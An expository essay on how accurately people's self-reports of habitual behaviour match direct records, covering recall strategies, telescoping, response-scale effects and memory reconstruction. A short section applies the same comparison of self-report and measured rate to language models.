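# Self-report and direct observation as measures of habitual behaviour, in people and in language models

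## What is compared when a questionnaire is checked against a record

A researcher who wants to know how often someone interrupts people can ask that person, or can watch them in conversation and count. Asking produces a self-report, which is a person's statement about their own behaviour, usually in reply to a fixed question. Watching, or direct observation, produces a record, such as an observer's tally or a log from a device. Asking is far cheaper, and psychologists rely on it heavily. Vazire and Mehl note in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that 70% of the personality assessment studies one journal published in 2003 used only self-reports. Researchers can also put this sort of question to a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and it will answer.

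To find out whether a self-report can stand in for a record, researchers collect both from the same people. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, did this with 90 business students. In groups of six, the students spent 40 minutes agreeing how to divide bonus money among six imaginary employees. Straight afterwards, each student reported how many times they had performed each act on a list. Observers later went through the videotapes minute by minute and counted the same acts. For "Interrupted someone else", the correlation between the students' reports and the observers' counts was .07. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so a value this close to 0 means that students who reported interrupting more often were hardly any more likely than the others to have done so. Interrupting was one of the 12 acts, out of 34, that the observers coded most consistently, so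 sloppy counting doesn't explain the low correlation.

And that question was about one meeting that had just ended, while "How often do you interrupt people?" covers months or years of conversations, most of which nobody recorded.

### Two senses of "habit"

In ordinary speech a habit is something a person does often, but psychologists who study habits usually mean something narrower. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, define habits as learned dispositions to repeat past responses, triggered by features of the context such as a place, the previous action in a sequence, or a particular person. In their account, the context triggers the response directly, without a goal in between, although goals play a part while the person is learning the habit. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, gives much the same definition: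 a situation prompts an act automatically because the person has repeated the act in that situation.

A behaviour can be habitual in either sense without being habitual in the other. Someone who drives a rented car twice a year may fasten the seat belt without thinking both times, so the act is automatic but rare. A surgeon may operate every day and still deliberate over every case.

Automatic behaviour can also be intended. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing and how habitual and intentional it was. By their account, habit triggered 65% of the behaviours and made 88% easier to carry out, while 76% matched what they intended. These percentages are high enough that many behaviours must have been both habitual and intended. All the figures depend on participants judging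 what had prompted their behaviour, which is much harder than judging whether they were, say, eating lunch.

Some questionnaires ask whether a person does something without thinking, but most ask how often they do it, for example how many times a week or in the past month. Frequency is also easiest to check directly against a record. A camera can record an interruption, but an observer has to infer whether it was automatic.

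### Traits as counts of acts

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) bases its theory of personality on how often people perform particular kinds of acts. It starts from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's view that a word like "generous" summarises the general trend of what someone has done so far. In Buss and Craik's version, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, relative to a norm for acts of that kind, so the statement can be true even if she was humble for an afternoon.

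Buss and Craik accept that, on this view, the trait does not explain the acts. "She issued the command because she is dominant" explains nothing if dominance is only a label for the trend that includes the command. But counting acts still helps predict behaviour. If one person performs more dominant acts than another during a week of monitoring, it is reasonable to expect the difference to continue, whatever its cause.

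Someone has to decide which acts count as examples of a trait. Buss and Craik asked undergraduates to think of the three most dominant women (or men) they knew and write down five acts that showed their dominance. After removing duplicates and vague entries, they had 100 acts for each of six traits, including some for aloofness that experts supplied because the students had listed too few. Panels of judges then rated how good an example each act was. They rated "I forbade her to leave the room" a central example of dominance and "I walked ahead of everybody else" a marginal one. A person's score for a trait is the number of such acts they perform over a stated period. In *Acts and dispositions*, Angleitner and Demtröder repeated the exercise in German and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait, so even a perfect count can leave it unclear which trait is being measured.

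The theory requires counts of observed acts, but in this early work Buss and Craik relied mostly on people's memories. They gave the six lists to 100 university students, who marked which acts they had performed and whether they had done so rarely, sometimes or often. On average, 79% of the students reported performing any given agreeable act, and 41% any given quarrelsome one. The students may really have been that agreeable, and they may also have found it easier to remember or admit doing the dishes than picking a fight. Buss and Craik said other methods were needed to confirm these rates.

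A standard map of interpersonal traits places dominance directly opposite submissiveness, and so predicts a correlation of −1 between them. The students' reports on the same lists gave −.13, and the other two pairs of opposites, aloof with gregarious and quarrelsome with agreeable, came out about the same. Buss and Craik offered two explanations. Some people may do more of everything, so that a busy social life yields many dominant acts and many submissive ones. Or some respondents may tend to say yes to whatever is on the list. The first would be a discovery about personality, which Buss and Craik compared to the discovery of general intelligence, and the second would be a defect of the questionnaire. They could not tell from the reports which explanation was right.

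The psychologist Jack Block made this objection in 1989. According to Gosling and colleagues, he complained that researchers in this tradition assumed that the act reports they collected were accurate. This matters because the theory treats a trait as nothing more than a count of acts, so a wrong count makes the trait score wrong. Adding up many acts helps with random errors on single items, which tend to cancel, but it does not correct for a person who exaggerates on every item.

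Other uses of self-report depend less on whether the answers match a record. Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, point out that how people see themselves affects what they do, even when they are mistaken, and that for something like self-esteem the person's own view is what the researcher wants to measure. A man who wrongly believes that he never interrupts reveals something true about his self-image when he says so, but his answer to the question about interruptions is still wrong.

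### Who reports, and when

In *Structure of Act-Report Data*, Botwin and Buss (1989) had both members of 59 dating couples report on their own acts and on their partner's. The partner's account is an informant report, a description of someone's behaviour by another person who knows them. It removes the person's own vanity from the answer, but the partner also works from memory, was absent for much of what happened, and is hardly neutral. Informants also know less about the reasons for an act. Paulhus and Vazire give the example of a witness to the theft of a candy bar, who cannot tell whether the thief was hungry, bored or making a point about corporations. This matters whenever the definition of an act includes a motive, as in "took the opposite point of view just to be contrary".

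So when two partners agree, that counts for something, but both of them may be remembering the same few vivid evenings.

Another approach is to ask about a shorter period, because people have much less to forget over an hour than over three months. In a momentary report, people describe what they are doing now, or what they did in the past hour, at times the researcher picks. Buss and Craik had in mind pagers that beeped at random intervals. Researchers now use phones, and Rebar and colleagues' six daily prompts are an example. The magazine The Psychologist describes another, in which Jessie Sun and Simine Vazire texted 434 students four times a day for 15 days and asked how they had felt and behaved during the previous hour.

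A momentary report is still a self-report, so it is a poor standard for checking other self-reports. Vazire and Mehl discuss an experiment in which participants and people close to them predicted events in the participants' lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat. Six months later, the participants reported what had happened, and their own predictions matched these reports better than the other people's did. But because each participant supplied both the prediction and the outcome, any quirk in how they understood "a joke that falls flat" affected both and increased the agreement, and reporting events sooner would not prevent this.

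Direct observation avoids the problem by having someone else count the behaviour. Gosling and colleagues used cameras and trained observers. Vazire and Mehl had people carry a small audio recorder through their ordinary days, partly because they doubted that people behave typically in a laboratory.

The questionnaire item also has to name something countable, over a period that the record covers. "I am a considerate listener" is a self-report, but no count would show it to be false. Some questionnaires are scored without regard to whether each answer is true. The Narcissistic Personality Inventory, an example from Paulhus and Vazire, has items about leadership, storytelling and good looks. The researcher counts how often the respondent picks the grandiose option, whether or not the respondent actually tells good stories.

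### Accuracy and bias

A researcher can check reports against a record for accuracy and for bias, and reports can do well on one and poorly on the other. Accuracy, as Gosling and colleagues use the term, is the correlation between reports and record, which shows whether people who report more of an act also perform more of it. Bias is the signed difference between report and record, which shows whether people report too many acts or too few.

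Take five people who run 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week according to their watches, and two sets of answers they might give.

| Runner | Record | Everyone adds two | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 3 |

When everyone adds two, the bias is +2 and the correlation is 1, because the order and spacing of the runners stay the same. The scrambled answers have the right average, so their bias is 0, but their correlation with the record is −0.3.

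The −0.3 comes from comparing each runner with the average. On the record, the five runners lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 away from the average of 3. In the scrambled answers, they lie 0, 2, −2, 1 and −1 away. The products of these pairs add up to 0 − 2 + 0 + 1 − 2 = −3. The correlation is this sum divided by the largest sum possible given the spread of the two sets of numbers, which here is 10. When everyone adds two, the distances from the average are the same in the answers as on the record, so the products sum to 10 and the correlation is 1.

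The average size of the error is two runs in both cases. When everyone adds two, each runner is wrong by two runs, while the scrambled answers are wrong by 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3. "People are off by about two runs a week" would be true of either set, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Which set of answers is better depends on what they are used for. A city that wants to know how much its residents run should prefer the scrambled answers, because they add up to the correct 15 runs, while the inflated ones add up to 25. A doctor studying whether running more is associated with better sleep should prefer the inflated answers, because the scrambled ones would rank the person who runs twice a week first. Paulhus and Vazire make a similar distinction when they discuss people's tendency to give flattering answers. Survey researchers would worry even if everyone flattered themselves equally, because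 the total would be wrong. Personality researchers worry mainly that some people flatter themselves more than others, because the ranking then reflects vanity as well as behaviour.

To measure bias, the questionnaire and the record must use the same unit. A researcher can correlate "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" with a count, but cannot subtract 14 interruptions from "sometimes", which is a good reason to ask for numbers. Gosling and colleagues replaced Buss and Craik's verbal scale with "not at all", "once", "two or three times" and "more than three times". A correlation also needs several cases to compare. The runners' correlation is across people, so it can't be calculated for one runner with one answer. For a single runner, the researcher would need several behaviours, or several kinds of situation, and would check whether the runner reports more where the record has more. Someone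 could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### What counts as a habit in a language model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Because the drawing is usually partly random, the same prompt (the text that a user sends) can lead to different replies, and a single reply shows little about what the model usually does. A model's "habit" is therefore the rate at which it responds in a particular way. For example, a researcher might send 1,000 prompts in which the user asserts something false and count the replies that go along with it. If 300 do, the rate is 30% for prompts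 of that type, and it may be quite different for another type. The researcher can also ask the model how often it goes along with users who are wrong. If the model answers "about 10% of the time", the bias is −20 percentage points. Measuring accuracy requires more than one such pair of numbers, from several types of prompt or several models. So far, the comparison is the same as for the runners. But a runner has been on the runs and may remember some of them, while a language model normally keeps no record of its past conversations and so can't answer by remembering them.

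## How people work out how often they do something

When people report the frequency of something they do often, they usually recall a few fragments and infer a plausible number from those. Schwarz (1988) reviewed research on such questions in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* and concluded that people are least likely to search their memory for each occasion and count them. Having been on the runs therefore helps a runner less than one might expect when a survey asks how many times she ran last month.

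*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, divides answering a question into four steps. Effortmark's *Book review*, by a writer on form design, lists the tasks within each step. The first step is comprehension, in which the respondent works out what the question means and what its key terms cover. In the second, retrieval, the respondent chooses a way to search memory, recalls particular occasions or general knowledge, and fills in missing details, often from beliefs about themselves. In the third, judgement, the respondent decides whether the recalled material is complete and relevant, and uses it to make an estimate. In the last, response, the respondent fits the estimate to the answer options and may change it to make a better impression.

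In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model still leads to useful research but neglects motivational and social sources of error. For example, a respondent who wants to end a phone survey may barely search their memory.

### From the question to a memory

People can misunderstand even simply worded questions. Schwarz describes a British survey in which W. A. Belson asked people whether they had "looked at" any copy of various papers in the past three months, and then asked them what the question meant. Some thought "looked at" meant seeing the paper on a bookstall, while others thought it meant reading it fairly fully. Some took "any copy" to mean their own copy, and people tended to read "the past three months" as a vague "recently".

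Questions about habits often contain the word "usual", which leaves even more for the respondent to interpret. In *What Does ‘Usual’ Usually Mean?*, Edgar (2010) asked 76 people in American cities four questions from a survey of household spending. One was about their usual weekly expense for groceries over the past three months. When explaining how they reached their answers, they mentioned the three months only about half the time. Only 27% of those who lived with other people mentioned anyone else, although the questions were about the whole household. Some may have considered the time period or the rest of their household without saying so, but probably not all did.

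A person who understands the question may still have few separate memories to count, and the more habitual the act, the fewer there are likely to be. Memories of similar occasions blend into one general picture. The fortieth run along the same canal has the same route, shoes and scenery as the other 39, so the runner knows what a run is like but has few clues for telling one from another. Schwarz cites evidence that this happens with important events too, since people recall a single spell of unemployment more accurately than several spells. A regular schedule makes it worse. Conrad, Brown and Cashman (1998), in *Strategies for Estimating Behavioural Frequency in Survey Interviews*, point out that if every run is on a Thursday at six, the day and time no longer help to tell the runs apart.

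Good cues help people recover some of these memories. According to Schwarz, dates are poor cues, and what happened, where, and who was there are much better ones. Searching backwards from the latest occasion also works better than starting at the beginning of the period, which is what people tend to do. In an experiment he ran with Seymour Sudman, people asked how often they had eaten dinner in a restaurant over three months gave an average of 20.5. Others answered separately for Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants, and their answers added up to 26.0 on average. Without a record of the dinners, nobody can tell which figure was more accurate. Schwarz notes that researchers have often assumed, without checking, that the higher figure is better because people tend to forget everyday events.

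### Counting, multiplying and converting an impression

Blair and Burton (1987) found that people count remembered occasions when there are only a few, and tend to use a rate when there are many. For example, a person might recall that they do something once a week and multiply that by the number of weeks the question covers. Menon (1993) found that the kind of occasion also matters. People mainly counted irregular, distinctive occasions, and relied more on rates for other kinds.

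Both of these studies assumed that people either count or use a rate. Conrad and colleagues, who summarise them, found that some people do neither. In a telephone survey, they asked 106 Americans how many times in the past month they had done ten things, including using a cash machine, buying petrol and eating ice cream. After each answer, the respondent explained how they had arrived at it. Later they rated how regular each activity was, and how similar one occasion was to the next. The researchers classified the explanations and timed the answers from the recordings. For answers above zero, they found:

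| How the respondent got the number | Share of answers | Average answer (times a month) | Average time to answer (seconds) | Average regularity (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted remembered occasions | 27% | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.39 |
| Recalled a rate | 15% | 7.8 | 4.4 | 3.66 |
| Worked out a rate on the spot | 12% | 11.1 | 7.3 | 3.43 |
| Used a rate, then adjusted it | 9% | 11.9 | 6.7 | 3.65 |
| Converted a general impression | 18% | 12.3 | 6.2 | 2.91 |

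Most of the remaining answers came with explanations that the researchers couldn't classify.

One respondent who counted listed three trips for petrol: one that day, one about ten days earlier on a job, and one when the tank was nearly empty. Another reported four grocery trips, based on a habit of shopping on Fridays. Respondents who relied on a general impression gave no numbers in their explanations. One of them reported eight visits to a bank teller and explained only that the household was buying a house and so had been going there "a lot".

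When an act is rare and its occasions stand out, people count them. When it follows a schedule, they multiply its rate by the length of the period. When it is frequent but irregular, they rely on an impression, because there are too many occasions to count and no steady rate to multiply.

These classifications depend on what people said about their own thinking, which is another kind of self-report. The response times offer some independent support. When respondents counted, each extra occasion in the answer added about 0.84 seconds. When they recalled a rate or used an impression, large numbers took no longer than small ones, as one would expect if they were retrieving a single fact. When they worked out a rate on the spot, each extra occasion added 0.15 seconds. Conrad and colleagues suggest that these respondents counted occasions for part of the month, perhaps a week, and multiplied the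 result.

People can also judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, a strategy the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. This makes vivid events seem too frequent and dull ones too rare. Conrad and colleagues did not observe this strategy directly, but they suspect it lay behind some of the explanations they couldn't classify, because people may be unable to notice they are using it.

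Conrad and colleagues did not check the answers against a record, but each strategy is prone to a different error. Counting tends to give too low a number, because people are more likely to forget an occasion than to include one that doesn't belong. Using a rate gives a good answer if the rate is correct and exceptions are rare, but people may forget exceptions such as weeks when they were ill. They also tend to treat a month as four weeks, so twelve monthly answers from someone who does something every week would add up to 48 instead of 52, about 8% too few.

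Working out a rate also takes arithmetic, which people sometimes get wrong. Edgar found calculation errors in 6.5% of answers. One participant said she usually spent $45 a week on eating out, then explained that a meal cost 18 or 20 dollars and that "we do it 4 or 5 times a week", which comes to between $72 and $100.

People who answer from a general impression could overestimate or underestimate, because nothing in memory determines whether "a lot" means eight or twenty. Conrad and colleagues were most worried about this strategy. In the data, the resulting number looks the same as a careful count.

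### One month of restaurant meals

Suppose a woman has dinner at the same restaurant every Friday and eats lunch out twice a week. Last month she stayed at home for a week with flu, so over four weeks she had three restaurant dinners and six lunches out. Her bank statement would show nine meals. She then answers a survey question about how many times she ate in a restaurant last month.

If she counts, she remembers the Friday that was her birthday, the lunch when a colleague announced she was leaving, and a lunch when the waiter brought the wrong food. She also remembers her wedding anniversary dinner, which was five weeks ago. She answers four, which wrongly includes the anniversary dinner and leaves out six other meals.

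If she uses a rate, she counts one dinner and two lunches a week, which makes twelve meals in four weeks. The rate is correct for a normal week, but she has forgotten the flu. If she had remembered it and subtracted three meals, she would have reached nine.

If she goes by her impression that she eats out fairly often, she answers ten because that seems a reasonable number.

| Strategy | Answer | Error against the record of nine |
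|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4 | −5 |
| Rate | 12 | +3 |
| Impression | 10 | +1 |

Her impression gives the closest answer, but only by luck, since she might also have said ten if she had eaten out six times or sixteen. Over several months, an estimate based on her rate would have followed her real behaviour more closely, because if she started having lunch out every day, she would know it and multiply by a bigger number.

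Some survey respondents count occasions, while others multiply a rate or go by impressions. Two people who eat out equally often may therefore give very different answers, which lowers the correlation between reports and records even if the errors average out to zero.

### Dating errors, and how long a period to ask about

The anniversary dinner got into the woman's count through forward telescoping, which means dating an event more recently than it happened. In backward telescoping, people date an event too far back and may leave it out. *Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents* describes backward telescoping as usually the less frequent error. When it is, misdating adds more events to the count than it removes, and the total rises. Forgetting lowers the total, so it can be about right even when the person has forgotten some events and misdated others.

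People telescope, or remember events as more recent than they were, because they seldom store the date with the memory. According to Schwarz, they judge the date partly by how clear the memory is, so a vivid old event seems recent. Appel, writing about surveys of magazine readers in *Telescoping*, reports that people are more likely to make this error the longer ago the event happened. One would therefore expect a survey that asks whether people have read a monthly magazine in the past month and a weekly one in the past week to exaggerate the readership of the monthly.

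Researchers can reduce the problem by tying the start of the period to something people remember, such as New Year's Eve or a volcanic eruption. They can also use bounded recall, in which they visit twice and the first visit marks the start of the period. *Telescoping causes overstatement in recalled food consumption* (2020) describes an experiment in Ethiopia that randomly assigned people either to this two-visit method or to a single visit with no such marker. Telescoping led people to report too much food. According to the paper, the problem is more serious with one-week recall, which recent guidelines for surveys in poorer countries favour, because the errors are spread over a shorter period. For example, wrongly including one restaurant meal raises a three-month total of 26 by about 4%, but raises a one-week total of two by half.

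A shorter period leaves less to forget but makes each dating error count for more. In Sudman and Schwarz's restaurant experiment, people who reported on the previous month alone gave an average of 13.7 visits, while the three-month answers worked out to seven to nine visits a month. Of those who reported on one month, 62% said they had tried to remember particular visits, compared with 32% of those who answered the general question about three months. The higher monthly figure could therefore reflect better recall, but it could also include visits from before that month. Without a record of the visits, the two explanations are hard to separate.

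The numbers people choose also contain clues to how they reached them. In a study by Conrad and colleagues, when respondents used rates, their answers clustered at 4, 8 and 12, which are weekly rates multiplied by four. When they went by impressions, they often chose multiples of five. Rounding nine to ten is a small error, but a multiple of five suggests that the person may not have had a number to round. To test such clues, the researchers tried to predict whether a respondent had counted, recalled a rate or used an impression. They used only the regularity of the act, the time taken to answer, and whether the answer was divisible by five. The predictions matched the classifications based on people's explanations 64% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

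### How the answer options change the answer

Many questionnaires offer a set of ranges to choose from instead of asking for a number. This looks like a harmless convenience, and it spares the respondent from having to be exact. In *Response scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack showed that the ranges can change what people report. They asked 132 adults in Germany how many hours of television they watched a day. Half chose from a scale with low ranges and half from a scale with high ones, and Schwarz gives the results in his review:

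| Low-range scale | Share | High-range scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0% |

Both scales have a boundary at two and a half hours, so the answers are easy to compare. On the low-range scale, 16.2% reported watching more than that, compared with 37.5% on the high-range scale.

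Schwarz considers two explanations for the scale's effect on reported viewing. People may assume that the middle of the scale represents the average person and use it to estimate their own viewing, in which case the scale should have the largest effect when they know little about the behaviour they are reporting. Or they may know roughly how much they watch and avoid the last option because it looks excessive, in which case the scale should affect what they say about themselves more than what they say about others.

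Schwarz and Bienias asked American students about weekly television viewing, using a low and a high scale. Some reported on themselves, some on a close friend and others on a typical student at their university. For the typical student, 71% chose an answer above ten hours on the high scale and 13% on the low scale, a gap of 58 percentage points. The gap was 37 points for a friend and 32 for the students' own viewing. This supports the estimation account, at least for a harmless topic like television. However, the 32-point gap is still large, since the students were reporting on something they had presumably done that week.

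The scale's effect depends on what other information a person has. Menon, Raghubir and Schwarz tested this in three experiments, reported in *Behavioral frequency judgments* (1995). People ignored the hints in the questionnaire when they could easily recall useful information about their own behaviour, but when they could recall none, they used the hints even where there was reason to doubt them. A scale should therefore have little effect on someone who knows they run every Thursday, and a large effect on someone who only has the impression that they run "quite a bit".

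A scale can also change what people think the question means. In another experiment that Schwarz describes, people reported how often they were "really irritated". Some used a scale from several times a day to less than once a week, and others used one from several times a year to less than once every three months. When later asked for examples, people who had used the daily scale described milder annoyances than the others did. They had apparently reasoned that nobody is seriously irritated several times a day, so the question must be about small things.

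### Asking sooner, and asking for minutes

If faded memories and vague scales cause the errors, asking about the last hour or two and asking for a number should help. Stone, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking to improve criterion and construct validity of retrospective self-reports*, tested both remedies on physical activity. The 258 American adults in the final sample wore a motion sensor on the thigh for seven days. Five times a day, they reported on a phone how many minutes they had spent sitting or lying down, standing, and being active at different intensities. Half the participants, chosen at random, reported on the previous five minutes, and the others on the previous two hours. All participants also rated how sedentary and how active they had been in words, from "not at all" to "extremely". At the end of the week, they answered similar questions about all seven days.

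The researchers scaled up the momentary reports to cover each person's waking week and compared both sets of minutes with the sensor.

| | Sensor | End-of-week recall | Momentary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes sitting or lying in the week | 4,402 | 3,085 | 3,867 |
| Correlation with the sensor | | .36 | .62 |
| Average minutes active in the week | 649 | 1,656 | 2,453 |
| Correlation with the sensor | | .38 | .31 |

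Asking sooner made reports of sitting much more accurate. The average came within 12% of the sensor's figure, compared with 30% for recall, and the correlation rose from .36 to .62. Asking sooner did not improve reports of activity, because the two correlations were too close to count as different and the bias got worse. The momentary reports implied nearly six hours of activity a day, while the sensor recorded about an hour and a half.

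Asking for minutes did not generally improve the reports either. Verbal ratings had correlations with the sensor from .32 to .41, about the same as estimates in minutes, except in momentary reports of sitting, where estimates in minutes correlated much more strongly.

Self-reports could be badly misleading about who sits more, which is what most surveys are meant to find out. The sensor recorded more sitting in older people than in younger people. All four kinds of self-report, including momentary ones, showed the opposite, though only weakly when people reported minutes. A researcher who had only the verbal ratings would have concluded that people become less sedentary with age.

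Forgetting can't explain much of this, since some participants only had to think back five minutes. Stone and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is the meaning of "active". The sensor counted only stepping as activity, so it would have recorded an hour of ironing as standing, whereas the person ironing might well call it light activity. Participants were given definitions and examples, but these may not have been enough. The researchers also suggest that people judge themselves against different standards. A man of 75 who compares himself with other men his age may call himself active after a walk he would have considered trivial at 30.

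## How beliefs fill the gaps in memory

A man who thinks of himself as active but can't recall what he did last Tuesday may assume that he went for a walk. If he reports the walk, he is using reconstruction, which means building an answer about the past from beliefs and general knowledge as well as remembered events. His answer may well be right, but if it is wrong, it will probably err towards what he already believes.

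The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people reconstruct their memories. He asked English readers to retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", from memory. They shortened it, dropped or explained away the parts about ghosts, and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so that canoes became boats. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) note that later research on everyday memory errors fits Bartlett's view.

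Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, describe a classroom exercise in which Leann Martin told her students some folk tales and had them retell the tales, alone or in groups of different sizes. Students working alone remembered a few elements and added enough of their own to make a reasonable story. The bigger the group, the more accurate the retelling. Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign that people know, at some level, which parts they heard and which they only presumed.

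The same review summarises an unpublished experiment by Kronenfeld and Armstrong that supports the same conclusion. They questioned people who had recently attended a talk in a room with a blue chalkboard, when every other chalkboard on campus was green. Most people said the board was green. The experimenter then badgered everyone about whether they might be mistaken. Those who had said blue stuck to their answer, while most of those who had said green quickly gave way. People who had filled in the usual colour were less sure of it, but this was not apparent from their first answers.

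In another experiment, Kronenfeld and colleagues asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. People agreed with each other more about the waiters' clothes than the waitresses', although none of the restaurants had waiters. Apparently they accepted the premise of the question and described what a waiter usually wears. Bernard and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because the design was simple. Still, it is another reason to be cautious when a self-report and an informant report agree, because both people may have filled the same gap in memory with the same belief.

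### Working backwards from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct their past in two steps. They start from what they are like now, which is easy to find out. Then they apply an implicit theory of the self, which is a belief about which of their characteristics stay the same and which change. They may never have put this belief into words.

Suppose a woman who drinks two cups of coffee a day has to say how much she drank five years ago. If she believes people's coffee habits hardly change, she will answer two. If she believes she has cut down since then, she will answer four or five. Either belief could be correct, but when she is wrong, expecting stability will make her past look too much like her present, and expecting change will make the two look too different.

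Michael Conway and Ross tested the second case in 1984 with students who signed up for a study-skills course. The students all rated their skills at the start. Some, chosen at random, then took the course while the others stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such shift. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it expected better ones and later remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

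Conway and Ross compared the students' memories with their own earlier ratings. Nobody watched the students study, so those ratings may have been wrong too. But they recorded exactly what each student had said, so the experiment does show that the students' memories changed, in the direction we would expect if they believed in the course. A survey that asks people to compare their current habits with their habits before a treatment could therefore find an improvement when nothing has changed.

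Beliefs can also affect answers about the present. Weisner and colleagues, in *Concordance between Ethnographer and Folk Perspectives*, compared children's reports of who was looking after whom with the judgements of trained observers. The children agreed with the observers about 80% of the time on whether they were caring for anyone, but a little less than half the time on who was taking care of them. Girls tended to over-report being caretakers and boys to under-report it, which could reflect beliefs about what girls and boys are supposed to do. However, girls also over-reported being looked after, which a belief that girls look after others doesn't explain.

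People may not need to reconstruct particular events to describe what they are generally like. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution and Episodic Memory*, cite two decades of evidence that people typically judge their own and other people's traits from summary knowledge. On this view, someone can know she is punctual without thinking of an occasion when she arrived on time.

A summary of this kind could hide the exceptions. But in *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory*, Klein and several of the same colleagues propose that when people retrieve a generalisation, they also retrieve episodes that contradict it, because these show where the generalisation stops applying. Thinking "I'm punctual" should then also bring to mind the missed train. If so, people have some protection against being misled by their own generalisations, at least for exceptions they noticed and stored.

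### Ratings that follow the meanings of words

People who fill gaps in memory by inference need some idea of which acts go together. The anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that people often get this idea from language. Their systematic distortion hypothesis holds that when people rate someone from memory, they give similar ratings to acts with similar names, whether or not the same people perform both. For example, most people accept that someone with self-esteem is probably a leader, yet Shweder found that people also believe most people with self-esteem are not leaders. He and D'Andrade concluded that people associate the two ideas and mistake that association for a fact about how often the two occur together.

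The evidence goes back to Theodore Newcomb, who studied boys at a summer camp in the 1920s. Observers recorded acts that bore on how outgoing each boy was, and later rated the boys on the same acts. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, reprint the correlations among five of these behaviours for 30 boys. Some of them were:

| Pair of behaviours | Correlation in the records | Correlation in the later ratings |
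|---|---|---|
| Tells of his exploits; loudly expresses delight or disapproval | .52 | .67 |
| Talks to counsellors more than he needs to; talks a lot at table | .48 | .77 |
| Tells of his exploits; how he spends the quiet hour | .29 | .97 |
| Loudly expresses delight or disapproval; talks a lot at table | .08 | .92 |
| Loudly expresses delight or disapproval; how he spends the quiet hour | −.14 | .88 |

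Across all ten pairs, the average correlation is .16 in the records and .76 in the ratings. In the records, a boy who shouted his approval was hardly more likely than the others to talk a lot at meals, while in the ratings the two almost always went together. Newcomb attributed the difference to "logical presuppositions in the minds of the raters".

These numbers alone can't show where the presuppositions came from. To find out whether they came from the meanings of words, Shweder and D'Andrade added a third set of numbers, obtained by asking people how similar the names of the behaviours were in meaning. An invented committee of four shows how the comparison works. During its meetings, an observer counts three acts:

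| Member | Criticises a proposal | Ridicules a colleague | Asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The members who criticise most also ask the most questions, perhaps because they have read the papers. Criticism and ridicule are unrelated, since one of the two frequent critics often ridicules people and the other rarely does. A month later, a colleague rates all four members from memory. She remembers C as harsh and gives her a high rating for ridicule, although C ridiculed someone only once. Other people, who have never met the committee, judge how similar the acts are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. The results might be:

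| Pair of acts | Correlation in the counts | Correlation in the ratings | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising and ridiculing | 0 | .80 | 6 |
| Criticising and asking | .89 | .30 | 3 |
| Ridiculing and asking | −.45 | .10 | 2 |

The researcher now correlates the columns, treating each pair of acts as a case. The correlation between the ratings and meaning columns is almost 1, while the counts column has a correlation below .1 with either of them. In this committee, someone who knew only what the words mean could predict the colleague's ratings better than someone who had the observer's notes.

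Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven real studies in 1979 and found a milder version of this pattern. Romer and Revelle report that the average correlation across these studies was .75 between ratings and meaning, .26 between counts and meaning, and about .25 between counts and ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade denied that stable differences between people fall into the groups of acts that words such as "dominant" and "friendly" suggest, but not that such differences exist.

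### Whether the counts were at fault

All this assumes that the counts show which acts really occur together. Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that many other things can lower the correlations between counts, including how the researchers define each behaviour, and that frequency counts can't capture complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade replied that this was "true but beside the point". They said they weren't trying to measure personality, and that without a simple and direct record nobody could tell whether memory had distorted anything.

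Romer and Revelle found a more specific fault in the records. Observers usually pick the label that best fits what they see and score the others as absent. If someone says "Only a fool would have written this", the observer must choose between criticism and ridicule, though the remark is both. The label not chosen goes uncounted, so the counts make similar acts look less related than they are. When raters later score every person on every label, one harsh remark can raise both ratings.

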